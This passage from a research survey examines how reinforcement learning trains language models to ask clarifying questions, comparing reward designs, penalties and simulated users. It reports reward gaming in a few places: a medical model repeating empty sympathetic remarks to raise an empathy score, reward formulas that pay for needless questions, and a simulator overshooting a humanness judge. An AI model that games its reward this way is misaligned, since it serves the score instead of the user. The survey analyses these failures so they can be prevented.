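A model can also exploit a judge that rewards empathy. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients. A judge model scored each message from −5 to 5 on eight qualities, including safety, empathy and how well it gathered information. Early in training, the model sometimes repeated sympathetic remarks that raised its empathy score but contained little information. As a hypothetical example, Lai and colleagues also warn that a model might collect rewards by repeating safe questions.

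To prevent such behavior, they combined the weighted scores with penalties that override them:

$$R_{\text{turn}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the safety score is negative}\\-0.75 & \text{if reasoning or accuracy is negative}\\\dfrac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{5\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score for a quality and $w_i$ is its weight. Safety, reasoning and accuracy each have a weight of 1, information gathering has 0.8, completeness and agreement with an expert's reply each have 0.7, and empathy and humility each have 0.5.

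These penalties don't necessarily stop irrelevant questions. The judge's instructions give an irrelevant or distracting question −5 for information gathering. If that question scores 3 on the other seven qualities, its reward is still $(5.4\times 3-0.8\times 5)/31\approx 0.39$. An excellent question with the same other scores would earn about 0.65. Training should favor the excellent question, but if rewards add up over a conversation, asking the irrelevant one as well still increases the total. Only the reasoning override seems likely to apply, if the judge finds the reasoning behind the question unsound.

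Removing the overrides raised the share of test responses with a negative safety score from 0.8 to 1.8 percent, or about four to nine in 500. This is modest evidence that the overrides improve safety, but we can infer little from it about repetition. Lai and colleagues read about 50 highly rewarded conversations a day during training and report that the changes worked, but they don't give counts of the repeated remarks.

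Training made the model's questions more relevant on average. On MAQuE, a test with simulated patients, the relevance score rose from 74.1 to 87.5 out of 100. The questions also covered more of the important information, but that score rose less, from 33.5 to 38.5.

### Questions copied from intake forms

Models can learn to ask about irrelevant personal details from demonstrations written like registration forms. A gym's form asks everyone for their age, occupation and medical history because the gym uses the same form for all new members, and for billing and insurance. SFT on demonstrations in this style teaches a model that "What do you do for a living?" often comes before advice, but not the reasons for asking it. RL may then preserve the habit.

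Many RL methods include a penalty for departing from the starting model $\mu$. For a single choice between messages, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(a)\propto\mu(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected reward after message $a$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model opens with occupation 60 percent of the time and with company 40 percent of the time, and it always gives the right advice in the end. If the unnecessary question lowers the reward by 0.1 and $\alpha$ is also 0.1, the best policy still opens with occupation 36 percent of the time. If asking lowers the reward by nothing, the rate stays at 60 percent.

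Lai and colleagues give an example of this kind of questioning. A simulated patient says he has had a cough for four days but doesn't mention that he has coughed up half a litre of blood. GPT-4.1 asked about fever, shortness of breath, the time of day, asthma, allergies, appetite and weight, but never whether he was coughing anything up. Each question is normal for a doctor, but together they didn't reveal the emergency. The researchers chose this case to show their own model's strengths, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 learned the sequence from forms.

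*IntentRL* provides some indirect evidence that models copy sequences of questions. Its training dialogues followed a map in which each answer leads to further questions, like a branching form. SFT on these dialogues scored better than GRPO on written dialogues but did worse with a simulated user. Luo and colleagues think SFT memorised particular paths. Tracing an irrelevant question to intake forms would require removing the forms from the training data and checking whether the model still asks it.

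### Memorised users

If training reuses the same invented people, irrelevant details can help the model recognise them, as in the example of the plumber with two cats.

Identifying a person this way takes few questions. With 100 training users and three questions that each have ten equally likely answers, about 91 percent of users give a unique combination of answers. The adviser could then recommend the right exercise to nearly all of them. Three questions about the five attributes that matter would leave two unknown, so memorising the training users may earn a higher reward than learning how to advise them.

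Wan and colleagues suspect that their baseline memorised its training users, but they did not show that this made it ask more irrelevant questions. If memorisation does have this effect, training on many more invented people should make such questions less common, because a few background details would no longer be enough to identify someone.

### Irrelevant or just unexplained?

A question can seem irrelevant to the user even though the answer could change the advice. In CURIO's exercise task, for example, the best strategy depends partly on age, personality and injuries, but someone who asks for a way to get fit may wonder why the adviser wants to know their age.

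Lai and colleagues describe a patient with a slipped disc and severe back pain that painkillers had not relieved. Their model suggested injections and asked about numbness and weakness in the legs, but not about bladder or bowel control. Loss of control can be a sign of cauda equina syndrome, an emergency in which nerves at the base of the spine are compressed. The judge gave the response a reward of −1 for this omission. A patient with back pain could easily find a question about bladder or bowel control embarrassing and irrelevant.

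In another of their cases, the parents of a four-year-old boy described crying fits and a failure to follow instructions. The model asked about his hearing, which led to the correct diagnosis of a hearing impairment. Because the parents had described a behavior problem, the question might have seemed off topic.

An assistant should leave out irrelevant questions and explain relevant ones whose purpose is unclear. The fitness adviser could ask, "Do you have any injuries? A bad knee would rule out some sports." The explanation lets the stranger decide whether to answer, and may also prompt them to mention a bad shoulder. Training with a simulated user who answers every question, explained or not, doesn't teach the model to explain its questions.

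Penalties for irrelevance can also discourage useful questions if they are based on wording. The simulated user in *IntentRL* flags a question as irrelevant when its wording is too different from everything on a list of what the user wants. A question about the user's knees may share little wording with "I want to get fit before the summer", even though the answer could change the whole exercise plan.

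A better test is to change the user's answer and check whether the recommendation changes. If the adviser recommends running to both a plumber and a teacher, and running is right for both, the question about occupation was irrelevant. If the recommendation changes when the right exercise does not, the adviser may have memorised a coincidental link between occupation and exercise. If the adviser asks about injuries and still recommends basketball to a user who mentions a bad knee, the question was relevant but the adviser failed to use the answer.

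## How can training make a model ask less and stop in time?

Training can discourage over-asking by making each question lower the reward, or by scoring what the question is about.

### Turn limits and penalties per question

The simplest remedy is a turn limit. *When and What to Ask*, for example, gives a model a reward of −2 if it is still asking on the last turn. A limit keeps conversations short but doesn't penalize unnecessary questions within it. If the fitness adviser may ask three questions and only needs to know whether the stranger likes company, it can use the other two to ask about occupation and pets without losing any reward. The same limit may be too low for a stranger with several injuries, where the adviser may need a fourth question.

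Telling a model about the limit can also affect when it stops, so *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) leaves the limit out of its standard prompt. Requiring a minimum number of questions also made models take more turns than they needed to reach that minimum.

A fixed penalty per question makes the model weigh each one. If $S$ is the score for the final answer, $n$ the number of questions and $c$ the penalty, the reward is

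$$R=S-c\,n.$$

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* scores whole conversations this way, with a penalty for length. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* sets the penalty per question, $c$, to 0.03, so three questions reduce the reward for a medical decision from 0.90 to 0.81.

A question is worth asking only if it raises the expected score by more than the penalty $c$. Suppose a question would raise the adviser's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.75. With a penalty of 0.02, asking scores 0.73 on average and answering at once scores 0.70, so the adviser should ask. With a penalty of 0.10, asking scores only 0.65, so training favours a guess.

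If the penalty is too high, the model therefore goes back to guessing, which the training was meant to prevent. In the example where a team sport suits only outdoorsy extroverts, asking takes 1.5 questions on average and raises the chance of success from 0.75 to 1. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.17 per question, the best policy is to tell everyone to run alone, which is wrong for a quarter of users.

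The first questions a penalty eliminates are those that help only people with rare needs. If one extrovert in twenty has a bad knee, asking about knees raises the success rate from 0.95 to 1, so a penalty of 0.10 eliminates the question. The question is still worth asking if the reward also counts the harm of sending someone with a bad knee to play basketball. The clinical study similarly gives a poor score to a decision that would suit a low-risk patient when the actual patient is at high risk.

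*Ask or Answer* (2026) trains a model to respond to health misinformation and penalizes each question more than the last, so each further question has to bring a larger benefit. This discourages long interrogations, but it also penalizes the last necessary question in a complicated case most heavily.

*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes discounting, which shrinks the final reward with every step. If each question multiplies the reward by 0.95, asking one more lowers the expected reward by about 0.04 when the chance of success is 0.75, but by only 0.01 when the chance is 0.20. Discounting therefore gives the model the least incentive to stop when a conversation is going badly.

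### Penalising the burden on the user

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalized each question according to the effort needed to answer it. Their method, PPP, trains a 36-billion-parameter model to find the code behind a software problem or to research a question on the web. They first rewrote precise requests as vague ones, which cut the software requests from 194 words to 11 on average. Only the simulated user was given the originals.

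The model loses nothing for a question that the user can answer from the original request, 0.1 for one that the user cannot answer, and 0.5 for one that would require extra work, such as inspecting code. It gets a bonus of 0.05 if every question in a conversation is easy to answer. The total reward is the sum of these amounts, the task score, and a score for following the user's communication preferences.

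In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues varied the penalties and the bonus. The last column follows from the other two.

| Reward | Questions | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalties removed nearly all the poor questions, but also 70 percent of the good ones. The bonus brought some good questions back without adding poor ones. These figures do not measure task success, so some of the good questions lost may have been unnecessary.

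In the main experiment, the effort reward's penalties and bonus made conversations less burdensome without hurting the results. On vague software requests, the full method reached an F1 of 56.3 for finding the right code, and 76 percent of conversations met the standard for low effort. Without the effort reward, F1 was 53.4 and 38 percent of conversations met the standard. After training, the model asked at least one question about every vague software request, up from half before, but still rarely asked about precise ones.

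The training program weakens the penalties by limiting the total reward to between 0 and 1 before it compares conversations. As a result, burdensome questions don't lower the reward for a conversation that scores 0 on the task, and the bonus adds nothing to a perfect score.

The preferences give users some control over how much the model asks. One simulated user wants no questions, another accepts them only at the beginning, and a third wants at least three. When programmers later tried the trained agent, they judged the amount of questioning about right in 79 percent of sessions, but some complained of generic or repeated questions.

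### Setting the penalty after training

The right penalty depends on the situation. Someone driving a car may not want to hear a long list of possible answers, while someone typing at a desk may prefer the list to another question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one model to handle different penalties by writing them into its prompt. The reward is

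$$R=\mathrm{F1}-\alpha n-\beta w,$$

where F1 is in percentage points, $n$ is the number of questions and $w$ is the number of words in the final answer. The model can guess what the user means, answer for several possible meanings, or ask. With $\alpha=2$, a question has to raise F1 by more than 2 points, and with $\alpha=20$ by more than 20.

For training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model generated conversations with a simulated user under nine combinations of penalties. For each query and combination, the training program found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the query's possible meanings. It then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeated the process twice.

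Averaging rewards across a request's possible meanings keeps training from favoring lucky guesses. Suppose the fitness adviser loses 0.1 for asking. With either an extrovert or an introvert, a lucky guess earns 1 and asking earns 0.9, so picking the best single conversation for each user would always teach the adviser to guess. Averaged over both types, guessing earns 0.5 and asking earns 0.9.

The table gives results for questions about financial reports, averaged over all the penalties.

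| Policy | Ambiguous: F1 | Ambiguous: reward | Ambiguous: asked | Clear: F1 | Clear: reward | Clear: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 52.3 | 42.4 | 0% | 71.5 | 56.9 | 0% |
| Always ask | 62.7 | 45.5 | 100% | 68.9 | 46.9 | 100% |
| Untrained, told the penalties | 55.3 | 11.5 | 18% | 69.5 | 42.4 | 5% |
| Trained | 65.7 | 54.3 | 43% | 79.5 | 65.7 | 21% |

Always asking a clarifying question raised F1 on ambiguous queries by about 10 points, so an average question was worth asking at a penalty of 2 but not at 20. The trained model asked less as the penalty $\alpha$ rose, even at values not used in training. The untrained model did not ask less, and on a second set of factual questions it asked more often when the penalty was higher.

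The trained model still asked clarifying questions on about a fifth of the clear queries. The reward partly explains this, since it does not penalize needless questions when $\alpha$ is zero. Berant and colleagues allowed only one question per conversation, so the experiment tests whether the model asks but not when it stops a series of questions. Someone also has to choose $\alpha$, and the researchers leave inferring it from a user's behavior to future work.

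### Measuring which facts matter

A penalty for asking doesn't teach a model which question to ask. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured in advance which questions matter for software problems. From 112 badly specified reports, they derived six categories of missing information, such as error messages, the expected behavior and the software version. They had GPT-5 remove different categories from complete reports and tested a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent.

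Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each category mattered. Error information had the largest value, 0.183, compared with 0.098 for implementation details and 0.057 for expected behavior. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is only approximate. They also argue that the facts people omit most often are not the ones that matter most, but their paper is inconsistent about whether error information or expected behavior is missing most often.

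They also studied which questions users can answer. "Which Python version?" is easy to answer, but a question about the order in which internal components run usually isn't. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not.

These measurements became rewards for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes a set of questions before the coding agent starts work. After SFT, GRPO trained it with the average of four scores:

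$$R=\tfrac14\left(r_{\text{new}}+r_{\text{varied}}+r_{\text{answerable}}+r_{\text{relevant}}\right).$$

The first three scores are the shares of questions that ask for something not already in the report, that are neither generic nor repetitive, and that the user can answer. The last score is the average of the questions' category weights, which range from 0.065 for external references to 0.34 for error information. The program checks the scores in this order, and a set of questions that fails a check gets no reward. Otherwise the model could earn a high score for answerability by asking what the report already states.

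Rewarding the repaired software directly would have taken too much compute, because the coding agent would have had to do a complete run for every set of questions. The table shows how the agent did on 250 problems after different models asked the questions.

| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Questions | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
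| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI after SFT only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI performed about as well as GPT-5, solving three more problems, but asked 41 percent fewer questions. Its advantage probably comes from what it asked about, since its questions were no more answerable than GPT-5's. About 26 percent of its questions concerned error information, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's.

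The effect of the answerability reward is harder to explain. Removing it lowered the share of answerable questions by only 3 points but the success rate by 12. The model after SFT asked a higher share of answerable questions than the finished model but solved far fewer problems, so answerability by itself is a poor predictor of success.

None of the four scores directly penalises the number of questions, but each is an average, so a weak extra question lowers the reward. On one problem, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. Averaging can also discourage a useful question. For example, a question about the error has a relevance score of 0.34. Adding one about implementation details, which scores 0.184, lowers the average to 0.26, even if the agent needs both answers.

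The model also asks all its questions at once, so it can't use one answer to choose the next question or decide to stop.

### Lists of missing facts and judges of questions

*When and What to Ask* checks questions against a list made for each request. To build its benchmark, AskBench, and its training data, a language model takes a question with a known answer, removes important details and lists what it removed. A medical question might lose the patient's age and history of diabetes. During training, a judge model counts how many of the $m$ listed facts the latest message asks about. With $k$ for that number, the reward before the last turn is

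$$r_t=\begin{cases}-2.0 & \text{if the model answers}\\-0.8 & \text{if it asks and } k=0\\0.8 & \text{if } 0<k<m\\1.0 & \text{if } k=m.\end{cases}$$

On the last turn, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and −2 for another question. An irrelevant question therefore loses reward immediately, whatever happens later.

The method needs existing questions with reliable answers, but no human labels for each conversation. In an audit of 50 generated items, 90 percent had a complete or nearly complete list of missing facts.

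Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on requests with missing details from 33 to 62 percent. The share of conversations in which it had every missing fact before answering rose from 21 to 68 percent. The share in which it asked a needless question after it had every fact also rose, from 0.3 to 3 percent. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning on similar dialogues asked such questions in 11 percent of conversations and was 43 percent accurate.

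Over-asking increased more in other tests. On IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the share of clear tasks that the model handled without asking a question fell from 100 to 62.5 percent. The reported rates are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight clear tasks. A version trained to correct false claims in users' requests asked needless questions in 46 percent of conversations on that task.

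The reward formula may contribute to this. As written, it gives −2 for answering before the last turn, even if the user has already supplied every missing fact, but only −0.8 for an irrelevant question. It also doesn't reduce the reward for asking about the same fact twice. A model that has all the facts early therefore gets more reward by asking questions until the last turn than by answering right away. Applying the −2 only while facts are missing would remove this incentive.

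*SpeakRL* has no list of missing facts. A judge model scores each question for relevance, clarity, specificity and similar qualities, and the reward adds this score to one for the correct format:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{clarify}}.$$

The training data still need another kind of annotation, labels for the turns where a clarifying question is necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 25,000 dialogues based on existing conversations about travel and restaurant bookings, and added these labels.

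A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way completed 46.2 percent of bookings, up from 25.6, and its conversations shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. A good early question can apparently save several turns of confusion. DPO on pairs of dialogues with and without clarification did about as well, at 45.7 percent, so the judge's scores may not have been essential. The training and test data came from the same part of the original dataset.

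This reward does not penalise unnecessary questions, and the researchers acknowledge that in other settings the model might learn to ask long or repetitive ones. The format score adds to the risk, because a message with reasoning but no question gets only partial credit.

Training can also reward stopping separately. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) trained models on logs of past conversations, with one reward for what to ask and another for when to stop. Both models learned when to stop much better than what to ask. A 7-billion-parameter model's rate of correct stopping rose from 16 to 93 percent, and its rate of good questions rose from 13 to 41 percent. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the same rates rose from 52 to 88 percent and from 13 to 37 percent.

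### Estimating whether the answer would matter

REVOIR, the method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, needs no training reward. It simulates the user's answers to estimate the value of information, and determines during the conversation whether the expected improvement is worth the burden of asking.

The burden depends on length. In the main test, a question of up to 100 words and an answer of up to 50 carry no penalty. Beyond those limits, the penalty rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. Adjusting the limits changes how much the agent asks, without retraining.

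On household tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences when it had examples of other users, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It also asked about one fifth as many questions. With GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. When the model was instead run at higher reasoning settings, it asked very little, and its answers did not consistently improve.

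REVOIR also accounted for users who could correct a wrong answer. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in a test with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method for which the total number of questions and corrections fell.

These savings require a lot of computation at every turn, and they depend on how well the model simulates users. If none of the simulated users has a bad knee, asking about injuries will look worthless. Chance errors can also make a useless question look slightly valuable, and picking the best of several candidates makes this more likely. If the question is short, no penalty offsets the error.

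### Number or relevance?

| Remedy | Effect on the number of questions | Effect on relevance | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Caps it | None directly | A suitable limit |
| Fixed or adjustable penalty | Lowers it | Indirect, through the outcome | A penalty that fits the stakes |
| PPP's effort penalty | Lowers it | Discourages questions the user can't easily answer | The complete request and a judge |
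| CLARITI's scores | Indirect, through averages | Rewards important categories | A study of which facts matter |
| AskBench's lists | Can raise it | Rewards asking for missing facts | Known answers and a judge |
| SpeakRL's judge | No penalty for extra questions | Rewards questions that look relevant | Marked dialogues and a judge |
| Reward for stopping | Ends conversations at the right point | None directly | Examples of when to stop |
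| Value of information | Stops when asking no longer pays | Asks only if the answer could improve the result | Simulated answers at every turn |

In principle, even a tiny penalty for asking removes irrelevant questions, because they bring no benefit to offset it. In practice, random variation between conversations can hide the penalty. If the adviser succeeds 70 percent of the time whether or not it asks about occupation, and the penalty is 0.02, the typical error in the difference between average rewards shrinks to 0.02 only after about 1,000 conversations with the question and 1,000 without it. Methods that score the question itself avoid this problem, but a wrong score directly trains the wrong behavior.

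In personal advice, whether the user can answer a question is also a poor guide to its relevance. A programmer may not know how a program works internally, but nearly everyone knows their own age and occupation. In the exercise task, the user's profile contains all 20 attributes, so the user can answer questions about the 15 irrelevant ones as easily as questions about the five that matter.

Relevance rewards don't teach a model when to stop asking. A stranger's knees and temperament may both matter to an adviser, but once the adviser knows that only swimming is safe, it no longer needs to ask about temperament. A reward based on a fixed list of important facts would still give credit for that question. A small penalty per question, the labels behind CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus, or a separate reward for stopping could correct this. The stricter simulated user introduced by Deng and colleagues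 instead makes vague questions unproductive.

None of these experiments compares the main remedies on the same task. A useful comparison would give each method the same users and turn limit, and count the questions that could have changed the advice separately from those that could not. A lower total could mean either that the model has learned which questions matter or that it has gone back to guessing.

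## Do skills learned with simulated users carry over to real people?

Researchers have tested most of these training methods only with simulated users. One exception is the agent trained on imagined conversations, which twelve people compared with GPT-3.5. A simulated user usually answers from a complete profile, never gets bored, and has no privacy to protect, so an assistant trained with such users may learn to ask questions that work badly with real people.

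### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

Most general-purpose models, when simulating users, made the agent's work easier than real people did. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. People wrote short messages 29 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15 percent of their messages, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o. A simulator might give a name, an email address, an order number and a date in its opening message, where a person would just ask for help with a return.

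The difference may be larger for personal advice. The participants read their goals from an instruction sheet, so they knew what they wanted and had nothing of their own at stake.

Each difference could distort what the fitness adviser learns. In the earlier example, asking whether a stranger likes company has a net gain of 0.4, but only because the stranger always answers. If only one real person in ten answers, the gain before the penalty is 0.05, which is less than the penalty of 0.1, so the adviser would do better to recommend something at once. Training with a user who always answers also gives the adviser no practice in making a question easy to notice. If the user volunteers extra facts as well, the adviser can end up asking vague questions, as Deng and colleagues found.

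A simulated user can also report its preferences perfectly, because they are written in its profile. "Are you an introvert?" and "What exercise have you enjoyed before?" therefore both lead to the right recommendation every time. Real people may misjudge their temperament but remember what they enjoyed. If the first question leads to the right exercise 70 percent of the time with them and the second 90 percent, the adviser should ask the second, but training gave it no reason to prefer that question.

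Simulated users don't get tired unless someone programs them to, as M R and colleagues did. Suppose an adviser has an 80 percent chance of being right after one question and a 95 percent chance after three. If simulated users never leave and there is no penalty for extra questions, the adviser will learn to ask three. But if one in ten real people gives up at each question, asking three helps only $0.9^3\times 0.95\approx 69$ percent of people, while asking one helps $0.9\times 0.8=72$ percent.

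A simulated user loses nothing by revealing its income or an illness, so training doesn't teach the agent to avoid opening with questions about these subjects.

### Does a more realistic simulator produce a better assistant?

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with a prompt based on their own findings. Some habits moved closer to people's, but GPT-5-mini's overall score for resemblance to real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

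Suh, Raj and colleagues proposed judging a user simulator by the assistant it helps to train (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, May 2026). They trained copies of one small Qwen model with GRPO, changing only the simulator. Some simulators used a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. Another used the same model after fine-tuning on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Judge models scored each conversation, which lasted up to five turns.

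The table shows how the trained assistants did on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and in conversations with two simulators. The simulator in the last column was fine-tuned on later WildChat data and was not used to train the assistants.

| Simulator used in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with basic role-play | Score with a new fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
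| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with varied personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants look about equally good with the basic role-playing user. Most of the experiments on clarifying questions test an assistant with the kind of simulator it trained with, and that test would have hidden the differences between these four.

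Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side and continued the conversation from the one they thought was better. The assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained one, which is not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent against the untrained assistant (95 percent confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent against the one trained with role-play.

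This is good evidence that the choice of simulator affects how people judge an agent's replies, but weak evidence about clarifying questions. The training rewarded general quality, and the participants' published explanations mention length, structure and tone. Like raters in ordinary RLHF, participants compared single replies, so they may have undervalued questions whose benefit would come later.

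Making the simulator larger helped only if it had been fine-tuned on data from people. When that simulator grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the share of WildBench requirements met by the assistant trained with it rose from 60.7 to 64.8 percent. Using larger and newer role-playing models as simulators brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suspect that these models write more fluently but don't behave more like users.

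However, fine-tuning a simulator on real conversations isn't always better than prompting one. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM-8B, a simulator trained in much the same way, resembled people less than most of the prompted models did. Zhou and colleagues think such specialised simulators have trouble following complex role-playing instructions. Training a model to ask about hidden facts requires a simulator that can follow them, because it has to stick to a profile. A simulated user that forgot about the bad knee would train the fitness adviser badly, even if it sounded real.

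Other work in 2026 has tried to make simulators more realistic through RL. In June, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to write replies that a judge model could not tell from a real user's. The judge saw both replies and gave a score $s$ from 1 to 7 for how likely the simulator's was to be the human one. The reward was

$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

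The cap at 5 removes the simulator's incentive to seem more human than the real user, a form of reward hacking that appeared in early experiments. When 360 people tried to pick the real user's reply, they chose the simulator's 57 percent of the time in chatbot conversations and 50 percent of the time on Reddit. When the simulator had only been fine-tuned, they chose its reply 49 and 41 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with the simulator. Their test also covers only one reply at a time, and a reply can sound human while revealing more than the real user would have.

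Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, found a related problem in negotiations between simulated people. Ordinary GRPO made the model better at reaching its goals but worse at keeping secrets. The model kept secrets better when training also used written criticism from a judge. This study did not train an assistant either, but a simulator that leaks secrets will reward an assistant for asking clarifying questions that pry.

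*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that writes a private assessment of the assistant's last message before it replies, including a rating from 1 to 5. The rating can serve as the reward, so training doesn't need a separate judge. The researchers used several simulators to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

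| Simulator | Source of the reward | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Role-play | Judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Simulator's rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | Judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with private assessments | Judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with private assessments | Simulator's rating | 41.4% |

RL with any simulator produced nearly all of the improvement. Training with the most realistic simulator raised scores by one to two points over training with basic role-play, and the scores of the assistants it trained varied by up to a point between samples. Dropping the judge had a clearer benefit, cutting computation by more than half. Naous and colleagues did not test the assistants with people. So more realistic simulators have produced somewhat better assistants, but only Suh and colleagues have shown that people notice the difference.

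### CollabLLM and its trial with 201 people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to work with users on documents, code and mathematics. Its reward for a message is the average score of the conversations that could follow. With $h_t$ for the conversation so far, $a_t$ for the message, $g$ for the user's goal and $f$ for a simulated continuation, it is

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t\mid h_t,g)=\mathbb{E}_f\big[R(h_t,a_t,f\mid g)\big],\qquad R=S-\min(\lambda N,1)+E.$$

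Here $S$ is the score for the finished work, such as the share of programs that pass their tests. $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $E$ is a judge model's score for engagement. In one example, a user requests a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one that also puts everything in lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM's first reply is a clarifying question. The wrong but complete program scores higher when a judge rates single replies, while the question scores higher when simulated continuations of the conversation are used.

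Two parts of the reward formula affect how many questions the model asks. The length penalty is capped at 1, which it reaches at 2,000 tokens for code and mathematics. After that, more questions don't lower the reward. The engagement score can also reward questions even when they don't help, because the instructions for judging interactivity give the top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

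To limit the amount of simulation, Wu and colleagues sampled three continuations per message and looked no more than two turns ahead, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. They first had GPT-4o write several replies at each point in a conversation, ranked the replies by the reward, and continued from the best one. This produced 500 training examples per task, most with several turns. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the best replies or trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse ones. They then continued training with RL, using new simulations to score the model's own replies.

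With simulated users, the version trained with DPO on its own replies solved 16.5 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 11 percent for the original model and 12.5 percent for the original model prompted to ask questions. On documents, its interactivity score rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, but similarity to the target text rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. The model trained on code also asked for clarification more often in a separate test of questions about stories. It did so for about 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16, and about 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10.

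In the human trial, 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a document with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model prompted to ask questions. They made notes on their topic, exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, and gave ratings from 1 to 10.

CollabLLM's documents received an average quality rating of 8.5. Its users spent 10.4 percent less time than users of the original model and 15.6 percent less than users of the model prompted to ask questions. One user of the prompted model complained of getting "the same questions over and over". During longer conversations, ratings of the interaction fell with the original model but rose with the other two.

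Wu and colleagues report a 17.6 percent increase in satisfaction, which seems to be the difference between the 56.9 percent of CollabLLM's users who rated their document 9 or 10 and the 39.3 percent of the original model's users who did. The average ratings differ much less. According to Microsoft's *CollabLLM* announcement, CollabLLM beat the best alternative by 0.12 points on document quality and 0.14 on the interaction, and saved users 129 seconds. Sessions lasted about 28 minutes on average, including breaks.

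The trial's instructions made participants more like the simulated users. Participants were told to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions, and not to paste in all their notes at once. GPT-4o-mini, which played the simulated users, was similarly told to start vaguely and supply details when asked. Participants also had to complete eight exchanges to get paid, so the trial can't show how many people would otherwise have ignored the questions or given up. Even so, one CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information.

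### When people ask about their own health

People with health problems often don't know which details matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real conversations with chatbots, reports that users may leave out context without meaning to. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to identify the condition in a medical scenario and decide what to do. Some used one of several chatbots, and the rest found help elsewhere. According to Sayres and colleagues, the models did well when they received the scenarios directly, but when people acted out the scenarios, accuracy fell by more than half, to the level of people without a chatbot.

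The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, and that the chatbots sometimes misled them (Nature Asia, 2026). Simulated conversations had not predicted these problems. The chatbots had no special training to ask questions, so the trial shows the need for good questions but doesn't measure the effect of asking them.

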